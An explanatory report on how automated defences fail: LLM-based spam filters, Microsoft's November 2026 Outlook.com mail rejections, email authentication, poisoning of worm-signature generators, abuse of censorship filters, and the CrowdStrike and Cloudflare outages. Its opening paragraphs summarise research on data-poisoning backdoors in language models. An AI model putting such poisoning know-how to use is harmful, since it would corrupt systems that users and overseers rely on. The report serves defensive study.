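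Filters built on language models have received little attention relative to their popularity. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, adapted two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, to classify spam and report that they are vulnerable to data poisoning. However, their poisoning test trained a model on one collection of messages and tested it on another, without any tampering with the training data. The test shows that a filter copes badly with unfamiliar mail, which matters in practice, but it provides little evidence of how much an attacker can influence what the filter learns.

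A result about language models in general may matter more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that planting a backdoor through the data used to train or adapt a model takes roughly the same number of poisoned examples even as the training set grows. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) planted a backdoor that made a language model misclassify security alerts, a task close to spam filtering. Kaspersky was reassured that 5% of a huge training sample is a huge number of messages. But if the near-constant number also holds for mail filters built on language models, which nobody seems to have tested, an attacker would not need many more messages to poison a larger training set, and a rule limiting each sender to a small percentage of the training data would still let in enough of them.

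## Outlook.com rejecting legitimate email in November 2026

In early November 2026, Microsoft's free email service rejected some of the legitimate mail that businesses sent to users with Outlook.com, Hotmail.com, Live.com and MSN.com addresses. An update to Microsoft's own spam rules, not an attack, caused its servers to refuse these messages instead of filing them as junk.

### From the first bounces to the rollback

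The fullest account, Heaton's *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (2026), cites the email security firm MailRoute, which logged its first refusals on Thursday 5 November. The technology site Windows Latest also saw bounces from at least that day, according to IT之家's *已修复：微软承认Outlook误拦正常邮件，被拒邮件需重新发送* (2026).

Each refused message went back to its sender with error code 550, which marks a permanent refusal, and usually with the text "Message lacks SPF/DKIM/DMARC Auth Records". SPF, DKIM and DMARC are ways of checking who sent a message. The text was at best partly right for most of the senders MailRoute saw. Most of the refused domains had working SPF and many had DKIM too, but they had no DMARC record.

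In the most informative experiment, the testing firm DMARKOFF emailed 16 test mailboxes at Outlook.com and Hotmail during the fault from a domain with no DMARC record, and all 16 refused the message. Once the domain had the simplest kind of DMARC record, all 16 accepted it. This is good evidence that the missing record triggered the refusals, but it doesn't explain why other senders found the fault intermittent, with one message bouncing and the next getting through, or why it also hit some senders with valid records, as IT之家 reports. Those senders may have had valid SPF and DKIM but no DMARC, or the rule may also have used signals that outsiders couldn't see.

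The error text was easy to believe because Microsoft had a real rule of this kind. Since 5 May 2025 it has required all three checks from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com. Microsoft announced on its support page for senders that failing mail would go to the junk folder at first and that rejection would follow "shortly", although BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported bounces from the first day. A small office answering one customer was far below the 5,000-message threshold. But when Windows Forum's *Outlook.com and Hotmail Reject Emails With 550 Errors* (2026) appeared on 7 November, Microsoft had confirmed neither a cause nor a change of policy, so a sender could reasonably have concluded that the rule now applied to everybody.

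It did not, as Dobler (2026) explained in *Outlook.com-Bounces* after Microsoft had withdrawn the update. Microsoft noticed the problem after users complained. According to its incident notice (EX1545193), the problem began at 6pm UK time on Friday 6 November and ended about 65 hours later, at 11:02am on Monday 9 November. Going by MailRoute's log, it would have lasted about four days.

### What Microsoft left out

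Only Microsoft 365 administrators can open the notice on Microsoft's site, but the University of Pennsylvania keeps a public copy. Microsoft explained in one sentence that a recent update to the spam rules "caused email messages to be incorrectly marked and blocked". A spokesperson later told *The Register* that Microsoft had fixed an issue that "may have prevented some email messages" from arriving.

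In the passages that Heaton and Windows Central's *Missing emails in Outlook?* quote, Microsoft does not say how many messages it refused, what the update was supposed to catch, or whether anyone tried it on a small share of mail first. It also does not explain the bounces on 5 November or mention DMARC. By contrast, Microsoft (2026) produced a full post-incident report within eight days of the separate Microsoft 365 outage on 12 November.

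The obvious guess is that the update applied the bulk-sender rule to everyone by mistake, which would fit the error text and DMARKOFF's result. But the bulk-sender rule normally produces the code 5.7.515, while these bounces carried 5.7.1 or 5.7.23. Confirming or ruling out the guess would require more information from Microsoft.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC can prove

The sender of an email can put any address in the From line. The three checks give the receiving server something to compare that address with. They all rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names.

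Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is a list of the servers allowed to send a domain's mail. A message passes if the connecting server is on the list for the message's return address, which need not match the From line. A failure doesn't prove forgery, because a legitimately forwarded message also arrives from a server that isn't on the list.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature to each message. A pass proves that the signature was made with the signing domain's key and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signing domain can still differ from the sender's domain that the reader sees. For example, Microsoft 365 signs a customer's mail with an onmicrosoft.com domain by default.

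Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) requires SPF or DKIM to pass for the domain in the From line. In the DMARC record, the domain's owner also asks receivers to handle mail that fails in one of three ways: "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (treat it as suspicious, usually by filing it as junk) or "reject". A pass proves that the message came through a channel the domain's owner had authorised, but the owner may be a criminal, or a criminal may have broken into an honest owner's account.

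Criminals can also pass all three checks with a lookalike domain of their own. AutoSPF's *Email Spoofing*, a guide from a company that sells such protection, acknowledges that a domain's records can't stop lookalikes or a familiar name displayed beside an unfamiliar address. In a study of successful attacks reported in BetaNews' *77 percent of successful email attacks impersonate trusted platforms*, 17 attacks passed every check. Far more, 77%, failed at least one check and still reached the inbox.

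A missing DMARC record is much weaker evidence than a failed check. Without a valid record, according to the Internet Society, the receiving server has no handling request from the domain's owner. Most domains lack a record. DMARCguard's *Message Lacks SPF/DKIM/DMARC (AS9031519)* reports the company's own count, which found DMARC on 30.4% of 5.5 million domains. Many of the others may never send mail, but the figure is low even for top domains, at 47.7% in 2025 according to Montreal Times' *DMARC, AI threats, compliance mandates, and the path to full email resilience*.

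The DMARC record that got DMARKOFF's message through was set to "none". The DMARC vendor Sendmarc warns that forged mail still reaches inboxes under this setting. Anyone can add such a record to their own domain in minutes, for free. A rule that rejects mail for lack of a record will therefore block legitimate senders who have never heard of DMARC, such as a plumber, but not spammers who add one.

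### Warn, junk, quarantine, delay or reject

A mail system can respond to a message it suspects in five main ways, which differ in who finds out about a false positive and whether anyone can recover the message.

| Lever | Who learns of an error | Can the message be recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver with a warning | The recipient, who can read the message and judge it | It is already in the inbox |
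| File as junk | The recipient, but only by opening the folder; the sender hears nothing | Yes, until the folder is emptied |
| Quarantine outside the mailbox | An administrator who reviews held mail, or the recipient if the system sends a notice | Yes, until the holding period ends |
| Delay | The sender's server at once, the sender perhaps hours later | Usually without anyone's help, when the server tries again |
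| Reject | The sender, if somebody reads the bounce; the recipient hears nothing | Only if the sender sends it again |

When a message is hostile, adding a warning or sending it to the junk folder is riskier than rejecting it. The recipient may click a phishing link despite the warning, and some people read their junk folders. The threshold derived earlier balances this risk against the harm of losing legitimate mail.

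There is still a reasonable case for rejecting suspect email rather than filing it as junk. If a filter wrongly files a contract as junk, the sender believes it arrived and the recipient doesn't know it exists. If the filter rejected it, the sender would at least learn from the bounce that it hadn't arrived. But the sender has to read and understand the bounce, and in November the text directed senders to their own settings when the fault was Microsoft's. Some bounces probably went unread, because booking and invoicing systems often send from addresses that no one monitors. Heaton advises businesses to start their search with the accounts, bookings and sales mailboxes.

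Delaying the mail would have done much less harm than rejecting it. The standard for mail transfer recommends that a server keep retrying for at least four or five days, longer than the 65 hours in Microsoft's notice. If the new rule had issued temporary refusals for its first week, most of the affected mail would have arrived late, without anyone having to resend it. Senders' servers queue mail this way whenever the receiving side is having problems, as they did in the 12 November outage that Alaa describes in *Microsoft 365 Outage Defers Mail to Outlook and Hotmail*. However, urgent messages such as login codes are useless by the time they arrive. A delay also only postpones the decision, so somebody has to review the results before the week ends.

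### Why recipients had nothing to search for

A mail server decides whether to reject a message while the sending server is still connected. The sending server names the sender and the recipient and offers the message, and the receiving server replies with a code. A code beginning with 2 means that it accepts the message and takes over responsibility for it, 4 means "try again later", and 5 is a final refusal. Microsoft's servers replied with 550, so the sending server remained responsible for the message, stopped trying to deliver it, and wrote the bounce.

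The rejected messages therefore never reached the inbox, the junk folder or a quarantine. Searching the mailbox would not find them, and according to IT之家, Microsoft could not restore them. Windows Central advised anyone still expecting an important message to ask the sender.

This also helps to explain why the fault lasted all weekend. Microsoft's own users had the most reason to complain to it, but they couldn't tell that messages were missing. Those who could were mostly outsiders, and many had closed their offices for the weekend. Users also couldn't correct the filter in the usual way, by clicking "not junk", because the messages never arrived.

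Microsoft had one good way to observe the problem, because its own servers issued every refusal. Comparing the number of refusals under each error code with the previous week's would probably have shown the jump within hours. An even better signal would have been a rise in refusals among senders whose mail its users had opened and answered for years.

### Exceptions that let forged mail in

On 5 November, the day of MailRoute's first refusals, Microsoft published *Email threat landscape* (2026), which describes the opposite failure, in which malicious email is delivered. Between July and September, Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious messages that forged the domains of well-known business services, most often DocuSign, which companies use to sign contracts online. Microsoft found that many of these messages failed authentication and were identified as malicious by its filters,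 but still reached their targets because exceptions set up by customer organisations or their users overrode the verdict.

Touil (2026) reports in *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks* that customers' exceptions applied to 63% of the forged business-service messages in September. Microsoft puts the usual volume at 41 to 46 million a month, so the exceptions would have applied to roughly 26 to 29 million messages. They may not all have reached an inbox, since Microsoft says only that "many" were delivered.

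Administrators usually add these exceptions to fix false positives. Suppose a filter keeps sending a law firm's DocuSign contracts to junk. After the third complaint, an administrator adds a rule that mail from DocuSign's domain should always go to the inbox. This stops the complaints, but the rule checks only the From line, which the sender can set to any address. When a forged DocuSign message arrives, it fails authentication and the filter marks it as malicious, but the exception still delivers it to the inbox.

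ITPro's *Microsoft 365 business users targeted with new DocuSign phishing scam* describes one such case. An organisation had changed a setting to reduce spam alerts about DocuSign mail. A forged signing request then reached an executive's inbox despite failing DMARC, and its "Review Document" button led to a fake page that asked for the executive's Microsoft login.

An attacker doesn't need to know which organisations have made an exception. So many companies use the same few services that a forger who imitates one of those services in millions of messages will reach plenty of inboxes where the exception exists. This may be partly why DocuSign tops Microsoft's list, although people's habit of clicking on its messages would be enough to explain it.

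The filter had already classified these messages correctly, so the exception needs to change rather than the detection. A rule that delivers DocuSign mail only if it passes DMARC would have let the law firm's contracts through and kept the forgeries blocked. An expiry date also helps, because an exception made during a fault like November's would otherwise remain long after the fault had ended. A regular report of the messages that each exception delivered despite the filter's verdict helps too.

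The narrower rule fails when legitimate mail doesn't pass authentication, either because a supplier has set up its records badly or because a forwarding service has broken the checks. Administrators are then most tempted to trust the From line alone, but it is safer to get the supplier to fix its records or to limit the exception to the server that forwards the mail. In January 2026, Microsoft gave similar advice for organisations that route incoming mail through another company's system first, recommending strict "reject" policies and a properly configured connection to that system. If these organisations enforce the checks loosely to keep the arrangement working, an outsider can send their staff mail that appears to come from a colleague.

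## Automatic blocking turned against legitimate traffic

An attacker can forge alarms in a supplier's or customer's name to get them blocked, but forgery isn't always necessary. Many services lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a colleague's user name can deliberately lock that colleague out.

Anyone who can cause the observation that triggers an automatic block can choose who gets blocked, even when the defence works as designed. An attacker can do this by forging an address or by sending hostile-looking traffic that contains something also found in legitimate traffic. Researchers studied the second method in detail in the mid-2000s, on systems that automatically generated filters against computer worms.

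### How Autograph and Polygraph wrote filters

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Defenders blocked worms with signatures, which are byte patterns that appear in a worm's traffic. Experts wrote these signatures by hand, which took hours or days. Singh, Estan and colleagues (2004) argued in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* that modern worms could spread too fast for any human response to contain them.

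*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) described a system that monitored traffic entering a network and first collected the suspicious part. Worms of the time found victims by trying addresses at random, so many attempts reached no machine. Once an outside address had failed to connect to more than a set number of internal addresses, Autograph treated it as a scanner. For the next 24 hours, it added everything that address sent over successful connections to a suspicious pool.

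Autograph then split the contents of the connections in the pool into blocks and counted how many connections contained each block. It ignored any block that came from only one address, because the source was usually a faulty machine rather than a worm. The most common remaining block became a signature. Autograph set aside the connections that this signature matched and repeated the process until its signatures covered a chosen share of the pool. An intrusion detection system could load the signatures directly and use them to block traffic.

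In one day's web traffic from a research institute in Berkeley, about 5% of the connections in Autograph's suspicious pool were innocent. When the signatures had to cover between 90% and 94.8% of the pool, they caught every known worm connection and matched no legitimate one. Above 94.8%, Autograph began building signatures from the innocent connections. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Kim and Karp tested the signatures on the same day's traffic that had produced them. In a simulated outbreak with 63 cooperating monitors, one choice of settings produced a working signature before the worm had infected 2% of the vulnerable machines, without producing any harmful signatures.

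Autograph needed one long pattern that every copy of the worm shared. A worm that re-encrypts itself for each new victim has no such pattern, but some short fragments must stay the same or the break-in fails. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) combined these fragments into three types of signature. One required all the fragments, another required them in a fixed order, and the third gave each fragment a score and blocked any connection whose total passed a threshold, much as SpamBayes does with words.

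Polygraph kept a pool of normal traffic and used it to estimate how many legitimate connections a signature would block. For one attack on web servers, the best single-fragment signature matched about ten of the 125,301 connections recorded over ten days (0.008%), while a signature made of several fragments in order matched about one. Both signatures caught every variant of the worm, and Polygraph needed only three samples to find them.

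### Teaching the generator a useless signature

A year later, in 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system in *Paragraph*. They assumed an attacker who could write the worm but could not mislabel anything, so every sample in the suspicious pool really was a worm. The Berkeley attack on SpamBayes also relied on correctly labelled messages.

The signature that requires all shared fragments is the easiest to defeat. The attacker adds 400 meaningless fragments to every copy of the worm, and Polygraph includes them all in the signature. The worm then drops one of these fragments and passes the filter until Polygraph collects a new sample and updates the signature. Then the worm drops another. The signature remains useless until Polygraph has collected 400 samples.

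In a simpler version, the attacker doesn't need to watch for updates. Each copy of the worm includes each of α meaningless fragments with probability p. After s samples, about α × p^s of the fragments have appeared in every sample by chance, so the signature requires them. A new copy contains all of those with probability p raised to that number, so the signature misses this share of new copies:

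F(s) = 1 − p^(α × p^s)

With 400 fragments and p = 0.995, a signature built from 100 samples requires about 242 meaningless fragments and misses 70% of new copies.

Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines, with the learner watching 1,000 addresses and distributing each new signature instantly. Without the added fragments, the learner needed only five samples, and the worm infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. Dropping the fragments one at a time raised this to 330,000, and the random version raised it to 305,000. The worm reaches about a thousandth of the remaining uninfected machines between one sample and the next, so after 400 such rounds 0.999^400, or 67%, are still uninfected, which matches the figure of 330,000 infections.

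### Teaching it a harmful one

Newsome and colleagues found a way to make Polygraph's scoring signatures either let the worm in or cut off the network's legitimate users.

Suppose ten words occur together in 1% of legitimate requests, perhaps those for one kind of page, and nowhere else. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, in each copy of the worm. Each word then appears in 30% of worm samples and 1% of normal traffic, so its presence multiplies a request's score by 30. Suppose also that the fragments the worm needs occur in one legitimate request in 10,000, so their presence multiplies a request's score by 10,000. The worm scores 30^3 × 10,000, or 270 million. A legitimate request with all ten words scores 30^10, about two million times higher.

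Any threshold low enough to catch the worm now blocks those legitimate requests too, and collecting more samples doesn't help. Polygraph chose its threshold by limiting the share of the normal pool that it could misclassify. If the targeted requests exceed that share, the worm gets through; if they fall below it, Polygraph blocks them, which Newsome and colleagues call a targeted denial of service. The Polygraph experiments used a limit of 0.001%, so the worm in this example would get through, and only traffic rarer than one request in 100,000 would be at risk of blocking. An owner who feared worms more than lost traffic would set a looser limit and expose more users to blocking.

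*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) examines allergy attacks, in which the attacker leads a signature generator to produce signatures that match normal traffic. The network's own filters then block that traffic. A reader's blog note on the paper, *Paper 4* (2007), attributes the weakness to systems that detect an attack by one method and write the signature by another.

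Autograph judges an address by whether it scans the network, then takes the pattern from whatever that address sends next, without checking that it is harmful. If several machines scan the network and then make ordinary page requests, content from those requests could become the most common block of text in the pool.

### Testing signatures against normal traffic

The natural remedy is to test each new signature on a sample of normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much. This takes few resources and should stop the crudest allergy attacks. But Chung and Mok later presented two attacks that such a test cannot stop if normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they say are common in practice.

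The test can only use past traffic, so a signature can pass on last month's requests and still match a page published tomorrow. A fresh sample creates a different problem, because an attacker can send harmless requests containing the worm's fragments, so that the correct signature appears to block legitimate traffic. *Polygraph* suggested using a sample perhaps a month old, from before the attacker had designed the worm. *Paragraph*, by the same researchers, showed that a patient attacker can get around this by planting decoy words in normal traffic first and building the worm around them later.

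Newsome and colleagues thought it more promising to run the vulnerable software under observation and record which parts of a request cause the break-in. Irrelevant fragments don't affect the software, so they should stay out of the signature. However, the vulnerable software has to run at each monitoring point, and close observation slows it considerably. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, supported this change of direction by proving limits on how quickly any system that only extracts patterns can learn from samples an attacker supplies.

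### Why an apparent sender proves nothing

The machine that sends an internet packet fills in its source address, and can write a false one, which is called spoofing. Some networks drop outgoing packets whose source address isn't one of their own, but others let them through. A defence that acts on a few hostile packets will therefore block whichever address the spoofer writes. Kim and Karp noted this danger for any system that blocks port scanners, and also that spoofed scans could bring an innocent machine's traffic into Autograph's suspicious pool.

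The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web and email traffic, gives the receiving machine a way to check a source address. To open a connection, one machine sends a request, the other replies with a number that is hard to guess, and the first must confirm that number. The reply goes to the source address in the request, so a spoofer elsewhere on the internet normally never sees the number and can't confirm it.

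Kim and Karp proposed that the monitor reply when somebody tries to reach an unused internal address, and count the attempt as a scan only if the sender completes the exchange. A real scanner may stay off the list by not answering. But a worm has to complete a connection before it can infect anything, so waiting for the sender to complete the exchange does little to weaken the defence against worms.

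Confirming a sender's address isn't always possible, because many domain-name lookups and some other services use a simpler protocol that lacks the confirming exchange. The exchange also shows only that the sender can receive traffic at that address. A whole office or thousands of mobile customers may share the address, and an attacker who controls one machine there can get all of them blocked without spoofing.

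### National filters that blocked chosen pairs

The worm-signature attacks were laboratory work on research systems. National internet filters provide better evidence that deployed equipment has the same weakness. *Your Censor is My Censor* (Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested filters in China, Iran and Kazakhstan. After detecting a forbidden request, some of these filters keep blocking traffic between the same two machines for a minute or more, even if the later traffic is harmless.

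Bock and colleagues sent forbidden requests from a server in Seattle to machines they controlled inside the three countries. They made the requests appear to come from their own test machines in 17 places around the world, then checked whether each test machine could still make a harmless request.

| Country | Usual length of block for web traffic | Does further traffic restart the timer? | Did the spoofed request cause a block? |
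|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.5 to 3 minutes | No | From never to always, depending on the locations and protocol |
| Iran | 3 minutes | Yes | Always |
| Kazakhstan | 2 minutes | Yes | Always with encrypted web requests; for 8 of 16 locations with unencrypted ones |

The filters reacted although nobody had completed a TCP connection. Bock and colleagues point out that requiring one would be difficult at national scale, because the two directions of a connection often take different routes and a filter may see only one. This also limits Kim and Karp's remedy, which lets a company with one internet connection confirm a sender but doesn't work for equipment that sees only half of the conversation.

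In Iran and Kazakhstan, a blocked machine prolonged its own block by trying to reconnect, because each attempt restarted the timer. In either country, an attacker could sustain a block on one service between two machines with less than one megabit per second of spoofed traffic.

The attack works only from a network that permits spoofing. The attacker generally has to be on the same side of the filter as the machine it impersonates, and both machines' traffic must pass through the same filtering equipment. In Kazakhstan, the unencrypted attack failed where the two routes joined only after the filter. The attacker gets no confirmation that a block has worked, and cutting off every service between two machines is much harder than cutting off one.

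Bock and colleagues knew of only one earlier case of someone using a national filter to block other people's traffic. In 2014, the developers of VPN Gate, a service for getting round censorship, noticed that China's filter was automatically blocking every address on their public list of servers. They added innocent addresses to the list and for two days controlled what the filter blocked across the country. Then the filter's operators began checking whether a listed address really ran the service. The filter was acting on a web page that its opponents wrote, so testing packet addresses would not have helped.

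In separate work from 2021, Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that attackers could also abuse ordinary company firewalls and intrusion prevention systems in countries without national censorship. This attack floods a third party with traffic instead of blocking the victim's traffic.

### Allow-lists, expiry and caps

Since no check on the trigger is complete, a designer also has to limit the harm a wrong block can do. One way is an allow-list, which names things the system must never block. Autograph had one for signatures. An administrator could review Autograph's output during a trial period and list patterns common in innocent traffic, and Autograph would then discard any signature contained in a listed pattern. An allow-list protects only what somebody thought to list, and a company that lists its bank may still forget a small supplier whose parts keep the production line running. Attackers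 can also use allow-lists to avoid being blocked, as the forged DocuSign messages did with customers' exceptions.

Blocks that expire limit the harm from accidents, because a mistake ends even if nobody notices it. They are less effective against a persistent attacker, who can trigger the block again. In China, Bock and colleagues found that four packets every three minutes could keep a block in place indefinitely in the case most favourable to the attacker. Expiry still forces the attacker to keep sending packets, which gives the defender more chances to notice. The Iranian and Kazakh filters weaken expiry by restarting the timer when a blocked machine retries. Retries are not new evidence that the machine is hostile, so a timer should restart only on fresh, confirmed evidence.

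A cap limits how many blocks the system may impose in a given period before a person has to approve more. Suppose a company's defence normally isolates two machines a day and has a cap of ten an hour. If a faulty rule or forged data triggers 500 isolations at once, 490 machines stay connected while somebody investigates. But if ransomware has actually reached 500 machines, the cap delays an urgent response. A cap also doesn't stop an attacker who wants to block only one machine, such as the payment server.

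An attacker can also use up a cap on purpose. Autograph's monitors shared the addresses of scanners over a channel with a fixed limit on traffic, and Kim and Karp warned that a spoofer could fill the channel with false reports and crowd out the true ones. Separate caps for different groups of machines would reduce this risk, because decoys among office laptops couldn't use up the cap for servers. Confirming the source before counting a report would reduce it further.

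### Automatic containment products

Commercial products now make such decisions inside company networks. *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024), a presentation on the Microsoft product described earlier, gives the product's confidence as "99%+", close to Microsoft's own figure of 99% precision. Even if the figure holds for ordinary incidents, a customer can't infer from it how often the product would be right about an incident staged to trigger it.

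Staging an intrusion should be harder than spoofing a packet, because the product correlates several kinds of signal and an attacker would have to produce consistent evidence in more than one. But someone who has stolen an employee's password can do that without forging anything, by using the employee's account the way an intruder would. The product would correctly flag the account as compromised and disable it, locking the employee out at a time the attacker chose.

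Customers can exempt chosen user accounts, devices, and internet addresses or address ranges from automatic action, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. Excluding a server prevents it from being blocked by mistake, but also prevents automatic blocking when an intruder takes it over.

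Microsoft also avoids some of this trade-off by matching the action to the type of machine. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* quotes the company's documentation as limiting automatic isolation, then a preview feature, to end-user workstations. For critical machines such as domain controllers, which check who may log in, the product can instead block particular ports and directions of communication, so the rest of the company may still be able to log in if the verdict is wrong. But the product has to recognise which machines are critical, and it could easily misclassify an old desktop computer that runs the warehouse as an ordinary workstation.

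These products are also acting on a growing range of systems. Appel, who writes a practitioner's guide to the product, notes that containment can block communication with devices the company doesn't manage. Microsoft also lists a preview of automatic actions in Okta, a login service, and in AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. A customer who prepared exclusions for office machines would need to review them before turning on these actions, because a mistaken action in Okta could cut a person off from every application they use it to log in to.

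## Security updates that disabled the systems they protected

A faulty update to a defence can disable every machine that runs it, with no attacker involved, whereas a mistaken block usually harms only the people and machines it applies to. The security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare caused worldwide outages this way in 2024 and 2025. Both published much more detailed accounts than Microsoft, which gave only one sentence about its Outlook.com rule update.

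### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's product Falcon runs a "sensor" on each protected computer. The sensor watches for signs of attack and can stop hostile programs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update that the sensor receives. One kind, new sensor software, went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

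The other kind, "Rapid Response Content", was data that listed patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. It let CrowdStrike respond to a new attack technique without changing the software. A program called the Content Validator checked each pattern, and CrowdStrike then sent it to customers without a staged rollout, in which a small share of machines would have received it first.

The file behind the outage, Channel File 291, held patterns for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike added support for these patterns to the sensor in February 2024. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of the new pattern type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

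Nobody noticed for almost five months, because the sensor never had to look at the 21st value. The 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, in both the automated tests and the four patterns that CrowdStrike released to customers in March and April. CrowdStrike later gave those trouble-free releases as one of its reasons for trusting the next one, but they had not tested whether the sensor could read a 21st value.

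At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator checked it against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read memory just past the end of the list and used the result as a memory address, which was invalid. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

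CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later but did not fix those that had already crashed. The bad file was still on their disks, and the sensor loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early. Many machines therefore crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the correction. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes these machines as stuck in boot loops.

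To repair a machine, staff had to start it in Windows' restricted "safe mode" and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that they had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. Microsoft released a repair tool that runs from a USB drive and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, according to SecurityWeek.

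Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. GeekWire reports that many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services, and that airlines were still recovering the next day. CrowdStrike reversed the update in little more than an hour, but it could not repair the crashed machines remotely because they could no longer receive anything from it. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

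The Stack criticised CrowdStrike for relying on a validator instead of testing how such updates behaved on real machines. The criticism seems fair, since testing on a single Windows computer would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike's build tools now check the number of fields, the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the tests put a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also tests each new pattern separately, then releases it to successively larger groups of machines, pausing after each group to look for crashes or a jump in false positives. Customers can choose when and where to install it.

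### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare's network sits between its customers' websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and passing on other traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score each request by how likely it seems to have come from an automated program. The model reads a file listing the "features", or traits of a request, that it uses to calculate the score. Every five minutes, Cloudflare's systems generated a new version of this file and sent it to every machine in the network so the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

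In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change meant to make its database more secure. The query used to build the feature file retrieved the column names of a certain table without specifying which database the table was in. This had always worked because the query had access to only one table of that name. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began giving database users explicit access to the underlying tables that store the data. The query then returned the columns of those tables as well, which filled the file with duplicate features.

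The software that handles web traffic reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample for a model that used about 60. The new file exceeded that limit. The software couldn't handle the error, so it failed, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website. Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to go from about 60 to over 200. Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference.

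The fault came and went because Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually across a cluster of database machines. If the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, it produced a bad file, which brought the network down. Otherwise it produced a good file, which restored the network. With a third of the cluster updated, for example, each new file would have had a one-in-three chance of being bad. The failure became constant once the change had reached the whole cluster.

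Changing the permissions gradually was sensible, but it gave no protection here because a single updated part of the database could produce a file that went to the entire network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose.

Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack because the failure kept clearing up and returning every few minutes, which an internal error doesn't normally do. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time, as if somebody were targeting both. Staff also knew of recent, very large traffic floods from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

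| Time (UTC) | Event on 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare starts changing the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' web traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Staff route two services around the failing software, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files |
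| 14:30 | An older file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Elsewhere in the same account, Cloudflare puts the first failures at 11:20. Whichever start time is correct, an automated test detected a problem within minutes, but staff took about two hours to identify it.

Customers still on an older version of the traffic software kept their websites up. But the older software gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of people. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, another Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare's email filter lost one of its sources of information about senders and detected spam less accurately.

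Some companies improvised ways around the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for them to answer afterwards, such as who approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone set up new tunnels or supplier accounts "just for now". Like the email exceptions for DocuSign, these workarounds can stay in place after the original problem is solved.

### A second global change, 17 days later

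On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. According to TechInformed, the flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and the React team gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0. Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* that its firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request's content in memory for inspection. Engineers began gradually rolling out an increase to 1 megabyte.

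An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with an emergency switch, using a different system that sends changes to every server within seconds. The older traffic software then looked for the results of the disabled test rules, found none and failed. The bug had been in the code for years, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before.

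The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls the change "seemingly innocent" but global. After the November outage, Cloudflare had told customers that it would prevent single updates from causing widespread harm, but it had not finished the work. After this outage, it suspended all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

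By spring 2026, Cloudflare had completed a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Most configuration changes now go out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects problems. A machine that receives a file it can't read keeps using the previous one, which should do little harm when Cloudflare replaces the file every five minutes. If no previous file is available, Bot Management fails open, so websites keep working without it. Cloudflare decided case by case whether other products should fail open or closed.

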